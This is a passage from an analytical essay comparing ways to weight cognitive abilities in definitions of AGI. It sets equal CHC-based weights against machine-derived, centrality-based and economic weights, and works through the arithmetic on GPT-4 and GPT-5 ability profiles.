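Under equal weighting, splitting an ability in two nearly doubles its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long-term memory storage and retrieval as separate domains, while Jolakoski and colleagues describe them as a single broad ability in their summary of CHC theory. Merging them would leave nine domains worth 11.1% each, and the total weight of memory, including working memory, would fall from 30% to 22%.

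It also matters which abilities are included. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the body. That is reasonable, but the choice comes from their view of what AGI means, not from factor analysis.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* audits several definitions of AGI for whether independent people could use them to settle a claim that AGI has arrived. It rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria. The CHC-based definition rates high on three: it has a usable test, requires breadth, and specifies which humans to compare with. It rates partial on stability over time, because its proponents can still change the weights, the adapted tests and the rule for combining scores. It also rates partial on the fifth criterion, because it doesn't state whether a system may rely on prompts from a person.

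The ratings are one person's judgement, and the audit's author says that independent raters still need to test the method. The distinction between a borrowed list and chosen weights doesn't depend on the ratings, though. If anything, the audit overstates the list's independence by describing CHC theory as a source that the definition's proponents cannot revise. Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, is a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. He has influence over the taxonomy, although he can't change the century of data behind it, and the theory is much older than the dispute about AGI.

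The audit also raises a problem that better weights wouldn't solve. Decades of research showing that a test measures memory in people don't show that it measures memory in a language model. A model may pass a test of general knowledge by searching the web, or a test of recall by keeping the whole conversation in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. The human categories have also fitted data from language models badly so far. For example, Ilić and Gignac's planned model with four CHC categories failed.

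### Reducing ten domains to two

Jolakoski and colleagues reduced the ten domains to two, fluid and crystallised intelligence. They were studying how relying on AI might change people's own reasoning over decades. Their equations describe a person's intelligence on these two dimensions, so they needed to score AI on the same two.

They assigned on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and speed to the fluid side, and knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, memory storage and memory retrieval to the crystallised side. For GPT-5 this gives

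fluid = (7 + 4 + 3) / 30 = 46.7%

crystallised = (9 + 10 + 10 + 0 + 4) / 50 = 66.0%

Jolakoski and colleagues left out vision and hearing because CHC theory treats them as broad abilities separate from both fluid and crystallised intelligence. But they acknowledge that the theory also separates working memory, processing speed and long-term memory from those two kinds of intelligence, and they kept all three. Their stated reason therefore doesn't explain why they left out vision and hearing.

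The next step weights the two dimensions equally. Each of the three fluid domains therefore has an implied weight of 16.7%, each of the five crystallised domains has 10%, and vision and hearing have none. Speed now counts for more than mathematics simply because its dimension has fewer domains.

The average of 46.7 and 66.0 is 56.3, very close to the original 57. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-5 scored 50% on the two missing domains together, close to its overall average, so leaving them out changed little. The two totals would be far apart for a model that was excellent at everything except vision and hearing.

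Jolakoski and colleagues then place the machine and their reference person on an IQ-like scale. The machine scores 51.9 and the person 95.7, so the machine's score is about 54% of the person's. They call this a calibration of their model, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. The caution is necessary because 100 on the machine scale means the performance of a well-educated adult, while 100 on the human scale is the population average.

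### DeepMind's framework, which has no weights

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) lists ten faculties but does not weight them or calculate a total. Its first author, Ryan Burnell, also led the 2023 study that found three factors in early language models.

Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
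- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The list comes from psychology, neuroscience and other cognitive science, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. An experiment or a brain injury can reveal an ability that all healthy adults share, which a factor analysis of healthy adults can't detect. But these methods don't produce loadings, so there are no numbers to turn into weights.

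Equal weights on DeepMind's list would also mean something different from equal weights on the CHC-based list of Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues treat general knowledge as a separate domain worth 10%, while DeepMind includes it in memory, and includes reading comprehension in perception. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues give only 2% to working out what others believe and spread other social skills across knowledge and vision. Both lists have ten entries drawn from research on people, so that research doesn't determine a single set of weights even if everyone agrees to weight the entries equally.

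Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a profile instead of a total. Researchers would give several private tests of each faculty to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools for both. They would then report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. The team leaves speed out of the ten faculties because it partly depends on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it alongside all of them.

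Anyone who wants to decide from a profile whether a system is generally intelligent still needs a rule. The team gives the example of a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which they say would probably do well in many real-world situations. They say a system below the median on even one is "likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts".

With a rule like this, strength in one faculty can't make up for weakness in another, so nobody has to choose weights. But the standard is strict. If people's scores on the ten faculties were normally distributed and all correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on every faculty. The other ten would each fall short on at least one, though most of them presumably manage well enough.

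Leaving out the total doesn't remove weights entirely, because researchers still have to combine several tests into one score for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest a simple aggregate or an item response model, and either would give some tests more influence than others. They also acknowledge that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build new tests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The profiles in the framework paper are of three hypothetical systems.

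The DeepMind team hopes that later studies will show how much each faculty matters for practical tasks. Such studies could provide evidence for unequal weights, but the weights would depend on the tasks, since weak planning would matter most in long projects and weak social cognition in work with people.

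## The arguments over which weights should define AGI

People who want to derive the weights from machine results and people who want to derive them from human research often mean different things by general intelligence. Some mean a pattern of correlations between abilities, while others mean a level of ability, usually that of a capable person.

### The case for machine-derived weights

In psychology, general intelligence refers to the correlations between abilities, regardless of how strong those abilities are. Krakauer thinks the AGI debate should use the term in the same way. The claim that AI is approaching AGI would then be about correlations between benchmark results, and it would imply that a single component will come to account for most of the differences between models. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai similarly describe AGI as a reflection of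 the variance shared by AI systems' results on different tests.

On this view, there is no special reason to use human loadings as weights, because abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines. A person who had never been able to form new memories wouldn't have much general knowledge. But GPT-5 scored nine out of ten for general knowledge and zero for memory storage, since it learned its facts in training and couldn't add to them afterwards. On the ten speed tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used, it got the points for reading, writing and calculating quickly, but none for the other seven, which include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer.

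Supporters can also say that their weights are checkable, since anyone can recalculate them from new scores or test whether the factors predict results on a held-out benchmark. When Krakauer removed each of the 22 models in turn from his four-benchmark table, the first component never rotated by more than 0.19 degrees. Nobody can run a comparable check on equal weights, because no test result could show that hearing should count for 5% instead of 10%.

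Model results can also be used to check whether two tests measure nearly the same thing. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine several kinds of thinking, estimated each model's ability separately in seven categories. Few of these scores were far from the model's overall level, so giving each category its own share of an AGI score would mostly count the same ability seven times. Part of the similarity could come from the labelling, though, because each question had only one main category even if it needed several abilities.

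Defining AGI by correlations is a problem because correlations don't depend on how good the systems are. Suppose ten models score 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, each getting the same score on every test. All the correlations are 1 and a single component captures all the variance, so the models are perfectly general by this standard, although the best one gets 90% of the questions wrong.

Krakauer's own results show a milder form of the problem. He measures the effective number of dimensions in a table as

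(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

which is 1 when one component captures everything and 5 when five components have equal shares. Between his second and third periods, the models' average performance rose from 59% to 80%, while the number of dimensions rose from 1.19 to 1.62. He concludes that AI is not developing towards AGI. That follows from his definition, but many people would find it odd to say that models moved away from general intelligence while their average scores rose by 21 points.

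Correlations also describe a group of models, so they can't show whether one particular system is AGI. Krakauer does calculate a general score for each model, but his scale runs from 0 for the weakest model in his table (Llama 2 70B Chat) to 100 for the strongest (OpenAI's o1-preview). A definition of AGI needs a fixed end point, and this one would move if he added a much better model. GPT-4's score of 58 would then fall although GPT-4 hadn't changed.

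### The case for human-derived weights

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people. Hendrycks and colleagues start from research on humans because humans are the only example of general intelligence. If the standard is a well-educated adult, the list of abilities should describe what such an adult can do, including abilities on which current models do not differ.

A list taken from older research is also harder to adjust in a system's favour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that nobody can narrow the list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision, so a system can't pass by doing well on a favourable subset. Weights derived from models' benchmark results can change without anyone deciding to change them. If companies shift their effort from vision to coding, the differences between models change, and so do the weights.

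Calculating machine-derived weights once and then freezing them would stop the drift, but the weights would permanently reflect whatever companies happened to be working on that year. Freezing the corrected shares from the 2023 study of 29 early models, for example, would have made predicting the next piece of text a fifth of the definition of general intelligence.

The human list also includes abilities that every model lacks, such as memory storage, and models' benchmark results can't be used to weight those abilities. This is the most important point on either side, because a definition of AGI has to cover systems that may not exist yet.

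But research on human abilities makes it easier to list them than to weight them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also takes its abilities from CHC theory, yet it gives half of its generality score to one domain of sensory and motor skills. Quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning get 12.5% each. Memory and speed get no weight because the framework measures them elsewhere. A system scores 1 on a domain it covers, 0.5 on one it partly covers, and 0 otherwise.

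Suppose a rater gives GPT-5 full marks for quantitative and verbal reasoning and half marks for fluid and visual reasoning. GPT-5 then scores 37.5% if the rater decides that a system without a body has no sensory and motor skills, or 62.5% if the rater counts its vision and hearing as partial coverage of those skills. That one judgement changes the total by 25 points, and both totals come from the same human taxonomy that gave 57% under equal weights.

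The human list also has gaps. None of its ten domains is programming, which accounted for 31% of the loading weight in the 156-model study. Hendrycks and colleagues measure what well-educated people can generally do, and most of those people can't write software. The omission is consistent with that approach, but it leaves out one of the main things AI companies have improved.

It is also unclear whether evidence about people carries over to language models. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two well-supported claims don't automatically support a conclusion drawn from combining them. He gives the example of legal research software, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they had built it. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

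Before combining two studies, Reynolds asks whether they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or whether someone has separately justified any mismatch. For AGI weights, one study might show that reasoning has a high loading among adults, and another that a particular test measures reasoning in a language model. These findings don't show that reasoning deserves a high weight in a score for language models, because the loading describes a different object and population. This objection applies more to weights based on human loadings than to equal weights, which don't depend on loadings.

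### One profile under different weights

GPT-5's profile is still the newest from Hendrycks and colleagues. Recalculating its total shows how much depends on the choice of weights.

Leaderboards of text benchmarks mostly cover four of the ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning. Loadings on such benchmarks tend to be nearly equal, so weighting these four domains at 25% each roughly approximates machine-derived weights. GPT-5 scored 9, 10, 10 and 7 on them, for a total of 36 out of 40, or 90%.

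A stricter version calculates the weights from the ten-domain profiles. Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have such profiles, so the result is a demonstration, not a serious estimate. With only two systems, the first component of the unstandardised scores weights each domain in proportion to the gap between their scores on it. Reasoning gets 23%, mathematics and hearing 20% each, reading/writing and vision 13% each, working memory 7% and general knowledge 3%. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed get zero weight because the two systems score the same on them.

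| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Highest possible score with no memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each of the ten domains | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| 25% for each of the four text domains | 45% | 90% | 100% |
| In proportion to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 20% | 73% | 100% |

The whole difference between 57% and 90% comes from the six domains that text leaderboards mostly miss, on which GPT-5 averages 35%. If the four text domains together get a share w of the weight, and each group of domains splits its share evenly, GPT-5's total is

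90w + 35(1 − w)

Weighting all ten domains equally puts 40% of the weight on the four text domains and gives GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 would reach 80% if the text domains had 82% of the weight. The weights within the text group matter much less. GPT-5 scores between 70% and 100% on that group, however the weight is divided among the four domains.

Better leaderboards would close some of this gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ on vision, hearing and working memory, so those domains would get some weight once enough models had been tested on them. Speed and retrieval might also get some if other models differ on them, but memory storage would still get none.

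The gap-based weights also depend on GPT-4's scores. General knowledge gets only 3% because GPT-4 already had eight points out of ten. Hearing gets 20% because GPT-4 couldn't process sound and GPT-5 can. These weights have little to do with how important knowledge or hearing is to intelligence.

The rule for combining the scores can matter even more than the weights. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a family of averages:

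total = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores reduce the total more, and the limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean. For an earlier version of GPT-5's profile, which added up to 58%, the total was 50% with p at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at −0.5. The paper averages the totals over every p from −1 to 1 and gets 24%.

These totals are sensitive to how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so the paper replaces zeros with a floor of one-millionth of full marks. That gives the 57% profile a geometric mean of 15%, whereas a floor of 1% gives it 39%. The paper notes that its 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but the agreement means little because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit.

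The geometric mean captures the idea that a missing ability holds back the rest. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% would raise the plain average only from 57% to 60%, but it would raise the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. On the four text domains, the geometric mean is 89% and the plain average is 90%, because GPT-5 has no serious weakness there. The choice of combining rule therefore makes little difference for someone who leaves memory off the list.

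### Differences between individuals and requirements for intelligence

One objection applies to machine and human data alike: a high loading doesn't show that intelligence depends on the ability.

Suppose performance on a job is the product of a memory score and a reasoning score. People's memory scores are evenly spread between 95% and 100%, and their reasoning scores between 40% and 100%. If the two are unrelated, memory accounts for less than 1% of the variance in people's performance. But a system with no memory would score zero however well it reasoned.

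A pattern across individuals can also be the reverse of the pattern within one individual. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, models that are better at mathematics may also be better at writing because their developers had more money, but extra mathematics training could still make one model's writing worse. Reynolds draws this distinction in his 2025 paper, which treats a single system as the thing to evaluate and patterns across a population as only background.

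This objection applies most strongly to machine-derived weights, because they are calculated entirely from differences between models. It applies less to equal weights, since the 10% given to each domain doesn't come from a factor loading. But the boundaries between the ten domains do come from differences between people. If people who were better at storing memories had always been equally better at retrieving them, psychologists might never have separated the two abilities, and memory would have had a smaller share of the total.

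Variance is still useful for choosing between models. A buyer doesn't need a test on which all the models score the same, so weights based on differences suit that decision well. But a definition of AGI has to set a standard, which can include tasks that every candidate fails.

### A human list with machine data to remove duplicates

One compromise is to use research on humans to choose which abilities count, and model benchmark results to identify redundant tests. The evaluator would first fix the domains and their weights, then collect several benchmarks for each domain and combine or drop those that rank models in nearly the same way.

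This solves the problem of duplicate tests, because the number of tests of an ability no longer affects its weight. Machine data are still useful within each ability, for instance to show that a new reasoning test adds nothing to the old ones.

Merging whole domains on the same evidence would be risky. Scores in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics usually correlate on leaderboards, so someone might treat the three as a single domain. That would leave eight domains weighted at 12.5% each, lowering GPT-5's total from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. The correlations behind the merger could also weaken when companies begin to specialise.

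The compromise therefore works best if machine data are never used to set the domain weights. Someone still has to choose those weights, but the choice is visible, and nobody can change it by uploading more tests.

### Weighting by centrality

Reynolds wants to weight abilities by centrality, meaning how much the rest of intelligence depends on them. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Structural:** other abilities build on this one. Without memory storage, for example, a system can't accumulate skills.
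- **Impact:** other abilities get worse when this one does. If reasoning declines, so do mathematics and planning.
- **Stabilising:** improving this ability makes the system's performance more durable.

Measuring these properly would take experiments that nobody could ethically run on people, such as disabling someone's memory. Reynolds therefore proposes starting with

weight = λ × share of human loadings + (1 − λ) × structural share

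The structural share is the researcher's own estimate of how much other abilities build on this one, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. He acknowledges that human loadings are correlations and don't measure causal importance. He also gives a set of illustrative weights, which can be applied to GPT-5:

| Domain | Reynolds's weight | Points for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 14% | 9.8 |
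| General knowledge | 13% | 11.7 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 13.0 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 12.0 |
| Working memory | 12% | 4.8 |
| Visual processing | 8% | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 8% | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 7% | 0.0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 7% | 2.8 |
| Speed | 6% | 1.8 |
| Total | 100% | 63.9 |

These weights undermine his own argument. His main complaint about equal weights was that a system with no memory storage could still score well, but he gives storage 7%, less than the 10% it had under equal weights and less than he gives hearing. GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 64%, and the maximum score for a system without storage rises from 90% to 93%.

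This follows from the formula. If storage has 6% of the human loadings and λ is 0.8, its structural share would have to be above 26% for it to get more than 10% of the weight. The formula is designed so that human loadings dominate, and those loadings describe people, nearly all of whom have functioning memories. Reynolds can reply that CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability, and that together they get 14%, as much as reasoning, though they would get 20% under equal weights.

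He recommends publishing both totals and concluding that equal weights did no harm if the totals differ by less than five points. GPT-4 scores 27% with equal weights and 30% with his, so equal weights pass this test. However, GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten domains, and two totals can be close because both obscure the same weakness.

Reynolds's proposal handles memory better with a separate requirement than with a weight. He would teach a system new material, test it in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later, and calculate how much it had retained. To get a stability score, he multiplies the retention score by two others, one for keeping the same profile of strengths under changed conditions and one for correcting mistakes, and takes the cube root. He uses a floor of one-millionth in place of zero, so a system that retains nothing can get at most 0.01 out of 1. His lowest tier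 for extra oversight requires a stability score of at least 0.75 and a weighted total above 60%, though he presents these cut-offs as templates. GPT-5 would pass on the total but fail on stability if it retained nothing. No weight on memory could have that effect, because a weight only takes away a fixed number of points.

Burnell and colleagues' rule about the human median applies the same logic to every ability. They also mention a stricter test, in which a system must match the best person in the sample on every faculty.

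Reynolds eventually wants to replace the human loadings partly with evidence from AI systems, by weakening or strengthening one ability at a time and measuring the effect on the others. This would be an improvement because it would test which abilities depend on which others. Researchers can't weaken an ability that a system lacks, but they could, for example, add a memory module and see what improves. Reynolds predicts that better retention would help with planning and tool use more than with one-off knowledge questions. If it didn't, he says, his claim that other abilities build on storage would be wrong.

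To combine the three sources of evidence, he would choose the mixture that best predicts performance in deployment, user satisfaction or success on long tasks. These outcomes could easily favour different weights. Users of a translation app may hardly care about memory between sessions, while a company that wants an AI system to run a project for six months would care a great deal. The experiments can show how abilities depend on one another, but choosing the weights still requires someone to decide what the system is for.

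### Weighting by economic value

Money offers a common unit for abilities that are otherwise hard to compare. An analyst could weight each ability by the estimated amount employers pay for work that needs it. Press reports cited by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Microsoft have gone further and considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of general intelligence because products without general intelligence, such as the iPhone, have generated billions of dollars. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

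That example counts against using profit, but it doesn't rule out using wages as weights, since a narrow product would still score zero on most abilities. Another problem with wages is that AI changes them. Suppose employers spend $80 billion a year on writing and $20 billion on nursing decisions, so writing gets 80% of the weight. A system that writes perfectly and knows nothing about nursing scores 80%. If the system then cuts the price of writing by 90% and employers buy the same amount, spending on writing falls to $8 billion and its weight to 29%. The system's score falls from 80% to 29% because it made writing cheaper.

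An analyst could avoid this by using wages from a fixed year, before AI affected them. The weights would then stay constant, but they would reflect one economy's wages in that year, including any that were too low. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, would get no weight.

Economic weights may also change less than their supporters expect, at least with current benchmarks. In Zhu's 2026 data, the four benchmarks that imitate paid work didn't form a factor of their own, so giving them extra weight probably wouldn't change the ranking of models much. It could still change the absolute scores, and therefore the date a system crosses a threshold.

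Reynolds separates economic value from general intelligence because a system could match an educated adult on every ability and still be too expensive or too slow for anyone to use.
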